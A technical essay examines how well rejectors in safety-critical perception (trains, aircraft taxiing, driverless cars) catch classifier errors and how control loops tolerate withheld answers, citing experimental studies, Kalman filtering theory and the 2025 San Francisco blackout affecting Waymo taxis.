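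## Can a classifier tell when it is about to be wrong?

The worked examples so far, in which the rejector catches 100 of 120 errors, use invented numbers. Khokhar and colleagues measured what real rejectors catch by fitting checks to five classifiers for tables of numbers and four for images. The results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than withholding answers at random.

The tables come from network traffic with six kinds of attack, a computer system with nine kinds of error, and a metro train compressor that can leak air or oil. The classifier has to separate normal operation from anomalies. To simulate surprises, Khokhar and colleagues removed some kinds of anomaly, such as oil leaks, from the training data but kept them in the test data. These unfamiliar anomalies made up about 20% of the test data for network traffic, 8% for system errors and 12% for the compressor.

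The table below gives results per 1,000 decisions for a random forest in a safety wrapper that combines an input check with an output check.

| Data | Errors without wrapper | Errors with wrapper | Answers withheld | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 123 | 25 | 223 | 98 |
| System errors | 62 | 14 | 92 | 48 |
| Metro compressor | 126 | Fewer than 1 | 126 | 125 |

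On network traffic, the wrapper raised the share of delivered answers that were right from 87.7% to 96.8%. It withheld 98 wrong answers but also 125 right ones, so only 44% of its omissions were justified. On the compressor data, it withheld nearly all the wrong answers and almost no right ones.

The input check produced nearly all of this effect. An output check alone, with a cut-off of 0.8, withheld about one of the forest's 1,000 answers on network traffic and did not change the error rate. For a single decision tree, it withheld nothing on any of the three data sets. With default settings, such a tree keeps splitting its training data until each group contains only one class, so every answer has a probability of 1.

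Logistic regression had the opposite problem. With the same cut-off of 0.8, it withheld 621 of its 1,000 answers on network traffic and let 17 errors through. About 37% of those omissions were justified, compared with 24.5% if it had withheld answers at random. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 after seeing the experimental results, so a designer who has to fix the cut-off in advance should expect to do somewhat worse.

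The choice of cut-off matters a lot. In the 2024 experiments by Khokhar and colleagues, the fixed cut-off for logistic regression on the compressor data withheld 56 answers in 1,000 and let 132 errors through. A cut-off adapted to the classifier's own scores withheld 210 and let 44 through, and a larger share of its withheld answers were justified.

### What did the input check learn from?

The compressor result is the best in the study and the hardest to interpret. About 120 of every 1,000 test inputs were oil leaks, and the input check rejected practically all of them. It rejected only 126 inputs in total, and the forest's answers to nearly all of those were wrong, so almost every error the forest made must have been an oil leak that it classified as normal operation.

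Khokhar and colleagues describe the check that recognised oil leaks as a binary classifier that decides whether an input resembles the training data or is unknown. In the 2025 tests they used two methods, extra trees (a relative of the random forest) and linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Both methods learn from labelled examples, so training them required examples of "unknown" inputs. Khokhar and colleagues do not report which ones they used.

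If those examples included oil leaks, the test only measured how well the check recognises a fault it was trained on. An engineer who has labelled oil leaks doesn't need a rejector for them, because they can add them to the classifier's training data so that it labels them "anomaly". In the same study, a stacked classifier that learned to treat omissions as anomalies reached near-perfect accuracy on the compressor data. This fits the same reading, because it shows that the check's signal was good enough to produce the right answer instead of just withholding the wrong one.

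If the examples were of some other kind, the check found a fault it had not been trained to recognize, with only about six false alarms per 1,000 inputs, which would be remarkable. Similarly, in the system-error data, the check rejected 82% of the unfamiliar inputs. These rejections account for practically all of its omissions, so it almost never rejected a familiar input. Such precision is easier to explain if the check had trained on the same kinds of error.

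A clean test would train the classifier on some kinds of anomaly, train the rejector on others, and test both on the rest. The compressor data have only two kinds of fault, too few for this test, but the network data have six kinds of attack, which would be enough. Without such a test, both results are weak evidence that a rejector can catch faults or attacks its designers did not foresee.

### The image results

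In their image experiments, Khokhar and colleagues used four neural networks from the 2010s and photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions. They made some test images unfamiliar by rotating them, changing their colours, adding noise or manipulating them to cause errors. They also produced altered images with a generative network.

On a network called DenseNet, the output check caught far more errors than the input check. On average over the three data sets, the input check withheld 32 answers in 1,000 and let 181 errors through, while the output check withheld 327 and let 51 through. These figures imply that the output check caught about three quarters of DenseNet's errors and that 40 to 50% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. About one in 13 of the answers it delivered was still wrong.

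None of the image results came close to the compressor result. A safety wrapper on another network, VGG11, had the best catch rate, stopping 90% of the network's errors on facial expressions. On flowers, output checks and wrappers were justified in only about 30 to 40% of the cases where they withheld an answer.

The figures for the input check on images are also inconsistent. Khokhar and colleagues report that the check rejected between 83% and 99% of the unfamiliar images, and that these images made up 20% of the test data. That would mean at least 166 omissions in 1,000, but they report 32. The figures may refer to different test sets, or one of them may be wrong, so they are a poor basis for judging how well the check detects unfamiliar images.

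The errors that get through also overlap heavily between networks. With output checks, DenseNet lets through 51 errors in 1,000 images and InceptionV3 lets through 65. If those errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 3 images in 1,000, but both were wrong on about 40. So on most of the images where one network gave a wrong answer, the other did too. Each task has at least seven classes, so the two wrong answers may differ, and a vote can still catch those cases. Voting left the fewest residual misclassifications of all the designs in the study.

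### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

When Khokhar and colleagues tested the output check on unfamiliar inputs alone, the random forest's confidence gave almost no warning. The check rejected none of the new attacks, none of the oil leaks and 4% of the new system errors.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its confidence doesn't necessarily fall as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose one of the trees splits its training data at a pressure of 8 bar, and the highest pressure in those data is 10 bar. The tree puts readings of 9 bar and 900 bar in the same group and gives them the same probability.

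In a neural network, confidence can even rise. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf showed this in 2019 for networks built from a very common component, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Along a straight line away from the training data, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between two classes' scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes and a gap of g, the probability of the higher-scoring class is

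p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>)

If the gap is half the distance, the probability is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at a distance of 10 and 0.99995 at a distance of 20. The input at a distance of 20 resembles the training data least, yet it would pass the strictest cut-off. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate it, doesn't solve the problem, because the same confidence then appears at a greater distance.

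The result applies to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but a camera image can only be so far away because its pixels have a maximum brightness. The result explains why high confidence doesn't show that an input resembles the training data, but engineers can't use it to estimate how often a classifier will make confident errors on images from a train's camera.

Deliberate manipulation can cause confident errors close to the training data. One method Khokhar and colleagues used, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image x as follows:

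x′ = x + γ × sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L)

L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Its gradient, ∇<sub>x</sub>L, shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the penalty. The method moves every pixel by the same amount, γ, in the direction that increases the penalty. Khokhar and colleagues set γ to 0.2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a fifth of the range, a change that a person would easily notice and an input check would probably detect.

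An attacker who knows about the rejector can design a stronger attack, for example by searching for a change that raises the probability of the wrong answer above the cut-off while keeping the image close enough to normal to pass the input check. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors of manipulated images by designing attacks with the detectors in mind. A rejector that catches attacks designed without regard to it may therefore still miss attacks designed to evade it.

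### Do better error detectors exist?

The monitor SPROUT feeds nine measures of uncertainty into a random forest to avoid depending on confidence alone. Its developers later tested it on data sets they had not used to train the forest. On one set of network data, logistic regression was wrong on 226 of 1,000 inputs, and SPROUT withheld those 226 answers and no others, which is the best possible result. On another set, it withheld about as many answers as a neural network called TabNet got wrong, but it missed many of the errors, so many of the answers it withheld must have been correct.

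The image version cut the AlexNet network's error rate on food photographs from 16.7% to 3.3% but made little difference on flowers and facial expressions. The most useful measures compared the classifier's answer with those of other classifiers. A measure of how unfamiliar the input was, based on how well an autoencoder could rebuild it, mattered much less.

SPROUT's developers had to refit most of its measures to part of each new data set before testing it. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that the signs of an error carry over from one task to another, but they don't show how SPROUT would perform if the data changed after deployment.

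Some larger vision models are better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right. In 2023, Ido Galil, Mohammed Dabbah and Ran El-Yaniv compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, a vision transformer, reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident. A network of an older type could not reach 99% at any cut-off, because some of its most confident answers were wrong. The transformer still had to withhold more than half of its answers to reach 99%, even though the photographs were of the kind it had trained on.

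Classifiers have more trouble telling when they are about to be wrong if the data has shifted from what they were trained on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. It breaks the shortfall down by cause and finds that data shift contributes separately. The usual ways of calibrating confidence barely narrow the shortfall.

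Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with short written descriptions, and their training data are far broader than those of the networks in the Florence group's tests. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), Hao Dong and colleagues pointed out that these models still make confident mistakes. They proposed also comparing the image with example pictures of the class the model has chosen. Across 17 data sets, this gave improvements of up to about 9% in a standard measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The gain is useful, but the method only works for classes that have good example pictures. For a train, "track clear" would need pictures from every season and kind of weather.

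### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

Much of the confusion about these results comes from failing to distinguish three things a detector can flag: inputs unlike the training data, wrong answers, and answers that endanger the system. These often don't coincide, as in this example of a train that travels at 120 km/h and needs about 700 metres to stop.

| What is on the track | Answer | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong? | Dangerous? |
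|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camel | "Obstacle" | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh snow, no obstacle | "Obstacle" | Yes | Yes | No, but the train stops for nothing |
| A cow 2 kilometres ahead | "Track clear" | No | Yes | Not yet |
| A cow 750 metres ahead | "Track clear" | No | Yes | Yes |

An out-of-distribution detector would flag the camel and the snow but miss both cows. In the third row, the camera has almost 40 seconds to correct the mistake before the train must brake, compared with 1.5 seconds in the fourth.

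Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it discards. Their experiments showed that a monitor can be very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety. The monitor best at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not always the best at detecting errors.

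Khokhar and colleagues' figures support this more strongly than their discussion suggests. On the system-error data, nearly all the inputs that the input check rejected were unfamiliar, but the random forest would have classified a third of them correctly. On network traffic, the same check rejected 222 of every 1,000 inputs, whichever classifier it was used with. The random forest was wrong on 98 of those 222, while another classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, was wrong on only about 16, although it made 269 errors per 1,000 inputs overall. Rejecting 222 inputs at random would have caught about 60 of those errors. Naive Bayes presumably labelled most of the new attacks correctly as attacks and made its mistakes on familiar traffic.

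Khokhar and colleagues write that a rejector should ideally reject every unknown input, because a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable and it can be better to be "safe than sorry". This conflicts with their aim of withholding all misclassifications and nothing else. Still, Naive Bayes may well have been right about the new attacks by luck, and a designer would be unwise to count on that. The cautious policy makes sense where omissions do little harm, but it needs a second check for errors on familiar inputs, since a high rejection rate on unknown inputs does not imply a low error rate.

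Whether an answer is dangerous depends on the state of the machine, so an image classifier's confidence can't reveal it. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, by Aryaman Gupta, Kaustav Chakraborty and Somil Bansal (2024), describes a detector for this third target. Its example is a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. This network outputs numbers instead of classes, but the difficulty is the same. An error of a metre could take the aircraft off the runway if it is near the edge, but matters little in the middle, where later images can correct it.

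Before any run, Gupta and colleagues worked out the positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway if the network kept steering it. This resembles calculating a recovery region in the Simplex architecture, except that it analyses the untrusted controller. They then used images from those states to train a classifier that flags dangerous images while the aircraft is moving. When it flags one, a fallback controller takes over. In their tests, this worked better than flagging large errors in the network's estimates or flagging images on which several networks disagreed.

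That comparison is good evidence for training a detector to recognize danger directly when engineers can simulate the whole control loop. The detector is still a learned classifier, so it can miss a dangerous image that looks different from the failures in its training data. Its training examples also depend on the aircraft's speed and steering. If either changes, a harmless estimate may become dangerous, and the engineers have to repeat the calculation.

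### When ranking by confidence helps

A confidence cut-off works if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Many errors do have lower scores, as in the image tests. A distant cow in fog, for example, may give a network nearly equal evidence for "obstacle" and "track clear", so it is sensible to withhold the answer.

An average error rate can hide the errors that matter. In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli stress that the distribution of false negatives matters when deciding whether an answer is safe enough to use. For the train, a false negative is an output of "track clear" when there is an obstacle on the rails. Suppose two classifiers each output "track clear" 1,000 times and are wrong 10 of those times.

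| Answers withheld, least confident first | Errors left, classifier A | Errors left, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 500 | 0 | About 2 |

All of A's errors are among its 50 least confident answers. Six of B's errors are among its own 50 least confident answers, but the other four are spread evenly over the remaining 950. The classifiers are equally accurate, and for both, confidence is clearly related to being right. But A can avoid all its errors by withholding 50 answers, while B still sends two trains in 1,000 towards an obstacle after withholding half its answers.

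Errors like B's last four can come from an unfamiliar object, a manipulated image or a wrong label in the training data. A stricter cut-off would remove them only by withholding many correct answers too. Evidence that the score doesn't already contain is more useful, such as a different sensor, a classifier trained on different data, or the images a second later. Designers can find out whether their classifier is like A or B by checking where its false "track clear" answers fall in the ranking. They should do this on data from a season or a line that they used neither for training nor for choosing the cut-off, since a classifier that behaves like A in summer may behave like B in the first snow.

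## How many missing answers a control loop can absorb

The most useful rejectors in Khokhar and colleagues' tests withheld roughly a tenth to a third of all answers. With a camera that takes ten images a second, about one to three answers would be missing every second, and a train that braked for every missing answer would hardly move. Whether such a rejector is usable depends on how long the controller can safely act on an earlier answer.

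### The train's allowance

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 200 metres, to stop, plus the 40 metres it covers in the two seconds that the brakes take to build up. If a "track clear" answer covers the next 300 metres, the train can run for another 60 metres on that answer before it has to start braking. This takes 3 seconds, or 30 decisions. In general, with a clear view of D metres and a build-up time of t<sub>b</sub>, an answer stays valid for

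t = D/v − v/2a − t<sub>b</sub>

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time a "track clear" stays valid | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 70 m | 23 s | 230 |
| 15 m/s | 142.5 m | 10.5 s | 105 |
| 20 m/s | 240 m | 3 s | 30 |
| 22 m/s | 286 m | 0.6 s | 6 |

Slowing the train from 20 to 15 metres a second more than triples the number of missing answers the control loop can absorb. At 23 metres a second the train needs about 310 metres to stop, so a 300-metre view isn't enough even if the classifier answers every time.

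If the classifier makes 36,000 decisions an hour and withholds 1% of its answers at random, a controller that brakes at the first omission produces about 360 brake demands an hour. Waiting for two omissions in a row reduces that to between three and four an hour, and waiting for three reduces it to one in about 28 hours. Thirty in a row would practically never happen. Even if the classifier withheld 18% of its answers, ten in a row would occur only about once in 950 hours.

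On these figures, the train could tolerate almost any omission rate. But they all assume that omissions are independent, and three seconds of fog will still cause enough omissions in a row to stop the train.

### Gaps that last

A simple model of fog uses the probability r that one omission is followed by another. The average gap is then 1/(1 − r) images long. In the table, the omission rate stays at 1% and only the length of the gaps changes.

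| Average gap | Gaps per hour | Stops per hour, braking at the 30th missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 image (independent omissions) | 356 | Practically none |
| 0.5 s | 72 | 0.1 |
| 1 s | 36 | 1.7 |
| 3 s | 12 | 4.5 |
| 10 s | 3.6 | 2.7 |

At a given omission rate, the train stops most often when the average gap is about as long as the allowance, because shorter gaps usually end in time and longer ones are rarer. A designer therefore can't predict how often the train will stop from the omission rate alone, which is the figure that tests of rejectors normally report. The designer also needs gap lengths, which can only be measured from continuous recordings of a line, not from separate photographs of flowers and food.

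*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how long failures of perception last. It models a driverless car that sometimes overlooks a hazard. When the car is driving fast between intersections, a hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average, or eight images at ten a second, before the car detects it or has an accident. When the car is driving slowly through an intersection, the average is almost 3 seconds. These averages come from model parameters, rates of 4,500 and 1,225 an hour, which describe missed detections rather than omissions. Still, an object that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next, and I would expect omissions to persist in the same way.

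### What an estimator does with a missing measurement

Control engineers have worked out how much missing data a loop can absorb when it tracks a number, such as a position or a speed. The best-known result, from 2004, is by Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. They had sensor networks with unreliable radio links in mind. In the simplest case, the quantity x changes in each cycle by

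x<sub>t+1</sub> = a x<sub>t</sub> + noise

If the growth factor a is 1.2, any error in the estimate grows by 20% a cycle until a measurement corrects it. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, keeps both an estimate and a variance P, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. In each cycle it first predicts, which raises the variance to a²P + Q, where Q is the variance of the noise. If a measurement y with noise variance R arrives, the filter then makes a correction:

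K = P / (P + R)

estimate ← estimate + K × (y − estimate)

P ← (1 − K) × P

If no measurement arrives, the filter skips the correction. It carries the estimate forward, and the variance keeps growing.

Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the mean squared error stays bounded only if each measurement arrives with a probability λ above

1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.2 the threshold is 31%, so the loop can lose more than two thirds of its measurements. In the paper's example, where errors grow by a factor of 1.25, the threshold is 36%. A small increase in λ across the threshold cut the simulated error by a factor of about 1,000. The filter also has to adjust K to the length of the gap. If it always uses the K that would be best without losses, the threshold in the same example rises to about 45%, according to the paper's formula.

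Censi (2009) gives a short proof in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*. After j missing measurements in a row, the squared error has grown by a factor of about a<sup>2j</sup>, and the probability of such a gap is proportional to (1 − λ)<sup>j</sup>. The average squared error is therefore a sum of terms of the form [a²(1 − λ)]<sup>j</sup>, which is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is below 1.

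However, a bounded error can still be too large to be safe, such as an error of a kilometre in an aircraft's position. Sinopoli and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the average variance, which in this simple case is Q / (1 − (1 − λ)a²). With a = 1.2, the limit is 3.6 times Q if half the measurements arrive and 156 times Q if 31% do.

The threshold also depends on how one measures error. Censi shows that the mean absolute error stays bounded if the share of measurements that arrive is above 1 − 1/a, which is 17% for a = 1.2. A later paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009), requires only that large errors stay improbable, and the threshold for that is never higher than the one for a bounded average. Rare, very long gaps dominate the mean squared error, so the machine's behavior does not change suddenly at 31%. For safety, it is more useful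 to know how long a gap must last before the error becomes dangerous. If the loop can tolerate a sixfold increase in error, and errors grow by 20% a cycle, that takes about ten missing measurements in a row.

The result changes when losses come in long gaps. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) notes that its analysis extends to losses that depend on the previous loss, as in the fog model above. In Censi's sum, the probability of a gap of j cycles now falls as r<sup>j</sup>, so the mean squared error is bounded only if a²r is below 1. If gaps average ten cycles, r is 0.9 and a²r is 1.3, so the mean squared error is unbounded even if 99% of all measurements arrive.

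### A wrong measurement is worse

The same equations show why a missing measurement does less damage than a wrong one. Suppose the filter puts a cow 500 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its measurements normally have a standard deviation of 1 metre. K is then 0.9. If the next measurement is missing, the estimate stays at about 500 metres and the uncertainty grows a little. If the next measurement is 600 metres, because the camera has confused the cow with a mast behind it, the estimate jumps to 590 metres. The standard deviation falls to 0.95 metres, as it would after a correct measurement, because the formula for P doesn't contain y. The controller then has an estimate 90 metres off and a variance that indicates an error of about one metre.

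Engineers often protect a filter by discarding measurements too far from the prediction, which turns some wrong measurements into omissions. With a limit of three standard deviations, the filter would accept only values within about 9.5 metres of the prediction, so it would discard the wrong value of 600 metres. But after a long gap the standard deviation may have grown to 40 metres, which raises the limit to 120 metres, and the filter accepts the wrong value. Each omission therefore weakens this check on the next answer, even when the loop can tolerate the omission itself.

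Several of the assumptions behind the 31% don't hold for a camera on a train. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge that losses may depend on one another and on the state of the system, for example when a target moves near the edge of a sensor network. Losses from a rejector are likely to depend on the state, because it withholds answers on hard images, and an image with a distant cow is harder than one of empty track. The theory also assumes that the measurements that arrive have random errors that average out to zero. A misclassification that the rejector fails to catch doesn't fit that assumption, particularly if it recurs in every image of the same object.

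A filter can predict where a train will be in three seconds, but no comparable method predicts whether the track will still be clear. A cow three metres from the track, walking at one metre a second, reaches it in three seconds, which is the whole allowance. The 60 metres in the braking calculation are therefore enough only for obstacles that were already on the track.

### Limits on losses within a window

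The train's rule so far counts only omissions in a row, so a single "track clear", even a false one, renews its permission for three seconds. Suppose the classifier withholds its answer on most images of a cow ahead but outputs a false "track clear" on 2% of them. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 images is 45%. Requiring at least three "track clear" answers among the last 30 reduces the chance of a false renewal to about 2%. When fog sets in, this stricter rule makes the train brake only slightly earlier, at the 28th missing answer instead of the 30th. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because errors on the same cow tend to recur.

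This rule allows at most 27 losses in any 30 cycles. Control engineers call such limits *weakly hard* and developed them for control programs that sometimes fail to finish a calculation on time. *SAW* (2020) contrasts them with hard deadlines, which a program may never miss, and soft ones, which it may miss at any time. A limit of at most m losses in any k cycles is between the two and still lets engineers prove that a system is safe. *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (2024) presents such limits, which also cap the number of consecutive losses, as an alternative to describing losses by probabilities.

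*Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) distinguishes between rules that require n successes in any order within a window, rules that require n successes in a row, and rules that forbid n losses in a row. The first kind protects the train against a lone false "track clear", but the last kind doesn't. According to *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), some earlier analyses covered only consecutive misses.

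To check whether a loop can live with a given limit, one can compare what it gains in a good cycle with what it loses in a bad one. Suppose each cycle with an answer reduces the distance from the desired state to 90% of what it was, and each cycle without one increases it by 20%. With at most 3 losses in 10 cycles, the distance after 10 cycles is at most

0.9<sup>7</sup> × 1.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.83

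times what it was, so the loop recovers. With 4 losses the factor is 1.10, and the calculation no longer guarantees recovery. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) derives a criterion of this type and describes it as a special weighted average between never skipping a cycle and always skipping.

These numbers depend on what the loop does in a bad cycle. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) assumes that the loop repeats the last control input, and measures the effect by the number of cycles needed to return to equilibrium. For the train, repeating the last input means continuing to run. The numbers also depend on the system's starting state, and *SAW*'s method looks for a set of starting states from which the system stays safe under a given limit. In the speed table above, for example, a limit that is safe at 15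 metres a second can be fatal at 22.

The method also applies to classifiers, but with one large gap. When calculations run late, engineers can derive a limit on the number of missing answers from the processor's schedule, as *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* does. They can't derive a limit on how many answers a camera's classifier will withhold because of fog. A designer therefore can't promise that it will withhold at most 27 answers in 30, but the controller can count the withheld answers and start the fallback when they exceed that limit. The proof then covers the time before the switch, and safety afterward depends on the fallback.

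### Waiting helps if evidence arrives

A control loop that can absorb missing answers gains time, and one simulation shows how much depends on how the loop uses it. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulates cars that warn each other by radio about hazards such as accidents and flooded roads, with some cars sending false reports. A car approaching a reported hazard has to decide whether the hazard is real before it comes within 250 metres, where it can detect the hazard directly.

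The car weights each report by the sender's trustworthiness and distance from the hazard, and by the report's age. It combines the reports into a margin between −1 and 1 and decides once the margin reaches 0.1 in either direction. Otherwise it withholds the decision and tries again a second later with the reports it has by then. If n reports of equal weight w agree, the margin is 1 − (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>, so a decision requires one report of weight 0.1 or three of weight 0.05.

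A car that is still unsure at 250 metres must still act. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three policies with a forced rule that decides as soon as one report is available. The figures are per 1,000 encounters.

| Rule | Missed hazards | Unnecessary detours |
|---|---|---|
| Forced decision | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Withhold, then keep driving | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Withhold, then follow the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
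| Withhold, then take the detour | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Cars that withheld a decision and then did nothing missed 37 more hazards than cars that had to decide at once. Only the best-guess policy had both fewer missed hazards and fewer unnecessary detours than the forced rule, in all 43 combinations of attack and share of attackers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut concludes that withholding is a waiting state that needs a policy for resolving it. Cars that could wait decided on average only about a metre closer to the hazard. Much as in Chow's rule, the choice between acting on the best guess and always taking the detour depends on how bad each error is. Always taking the detour is better if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as an unnecessary detour.

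The comparison is fair in that the forced rule used the same reports and weights, but that rule committed to an answer on the first report. The study doesn't include a forced rule that always waited until 250 metres, which would have collected the same extra evidence. The results therefore show the benefit of waiting more clearly than the benefit of withholding an answer. The study also has a single author, and no radio messages are lost in its simulation.

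In denser traffic, cars received more reports and could not reach an answer in 1.8% of encounters, down from 5.4%. Doing nothing led to 6 extra missed hazards instead of 37. A train approaching a cow may benefit in the same way, because the cow fills more of each new image. In fog, though, the next 30 images may add almost nothing, and the train then reaches the end of its allowance with no better basis for an answer.

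### Three frames before braking

A *persistence rule* applies the same idea to positive answers, so the controller acts on a detection only if it lasts. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested one in a driving simulator. They inserted errors such as phantom obstacles and real obstacles that briefly vanish, which an attacker can cause with specially shaped objects.

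In highway scenarios, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and 72.6% of the phantoms responsible lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When the controller required an obstacle to be present in three consecutive frames, false emergency braking fell by 63.7%. That reduction depends heavily on how long the inserted phantoms lasted, and an attacker who can keep a phantom in view for half a second would defeat the rule.

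The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. Ganiuly and colleagues don't report the frame rate, but at ten frames a second the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 30 metres a second covers 6 metres in that time. The simulated brakes engaged when a collision was 1.2 seconds away, so the delay would use up a sixth of the remaining time.

That is the best case, in which the detector finds the obstacle in every frame. If it finds the obstacle in a random half of them, getting three detections in a row takes 14 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds, which is too late. Getting any three detections, consecutive or not, takes 6 frames on average. With an unsteady detector, a rule such as "three of the last six" is therefore safer than "three in a row", although it lets more phantoms through. The danger from delay is realistic. Ganiuly and colleagues found that when a lead vehicle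 vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as new on its return and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. They don't report how the persistence rule alone affected that figure.

Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of runs without inserted errors, yet the shortest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds, which should not have triggered braking. The direction of the results is plausible, but a designer shouldn't rely on their exact size.

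### A graded answer instead of "no answer"

A classifier that withholds an answer discards whatever information it did have. It could instead pass a probability, such as a 20% chance of an obstacle, to the planner, which would use it to choose speed and path.

The hazard-warning study can be used to estimate how much information is lost when a classifier gives no answer. Its three policies share all firm decisions, so any difference in their results comes from the unsure cars. Comparing them implies that the best guess was right for about 78% of the unsure cars when the hazard was real and about 74% when it wasn't. This evidence was too weak for a firm decision but much better than chance, and a bare "no answer" would have left it out.

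Probabilities also let a planner combine weak evidence over time. If an image is three times as likely with an obstacle on the track as without one, five such images raise the odds of an obstacle by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, provided the images are independent given the state of the track. Five nearly identical images of the same shadow provide little more evidence than one, but a planner that treats them as independent would assign a high probability to an obstacle and brake. Five nearly identical images of a camouflaged cow could likewise lead it to assign a high probability to a clear track. Dependence between images can therefore produce a confident error in a system that uses probabilities, whereas in a system that omits answers it causes some unnecessary stops.

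Neither a cut-off nor a planner will react if the classifier gives a false "track clear" a probability of 99.9%. Graded answers need calibration over the whole range of probabilities, while omissions need the score to be reliable only around the cut-off. A planner that can receive any number between 0 and 1 is also harder to verify than one that receives three possible messages, for which engineers can at least count losses in a window.

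Much of the advantage of a graded answer comes from letting the planner react by degrees, which it can also do when answers are simply missing. Ganiuly and colleagues had the car slow down whenever its perception became unstable, without giving the controller any probabilities. In the highway runs with vanishing vehicles, collisions fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, and travel time rose by 6.8%.

The train can do the same. Suppose it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, half its full rate, from the first missing answer, and that this braking takes effect at once. It then has 7.4 seconds before it must brake fully, instead of 3, because it covers less ground and needs less distance to stop. With gaps of one second on average and an omission rate of 1%, full stops fall from 1.7 an hour to about one in 60 hours, and a typical gap slows the train by half a metre per second. With gaps of ten seconds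 on average, full stops fall only from 2.7 an hour to 1.7.

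## Does stopping make things safe? Evidence from the road

A train that brakes because its camera gives no answer stops on a line where signals hold back the trains behind it, but a driverless taxi stops in a street that buses, ambulances and other taxis are using. The best-documented case of what can happen next is from Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

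### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. It programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. In some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection until the reply arrives. When the car does this, it withholds an answer and a person has to supply it.

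The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. Waymo (2026) described the failure in more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, using its emergency records. The start time below comes from the power company, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

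| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking the way to a fire; ten minutes later, one is still on hold |
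| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The last row shows that suspending a service doesn't remove its cars from the streets. Someone still has to move every car that cannot drive on by itself.

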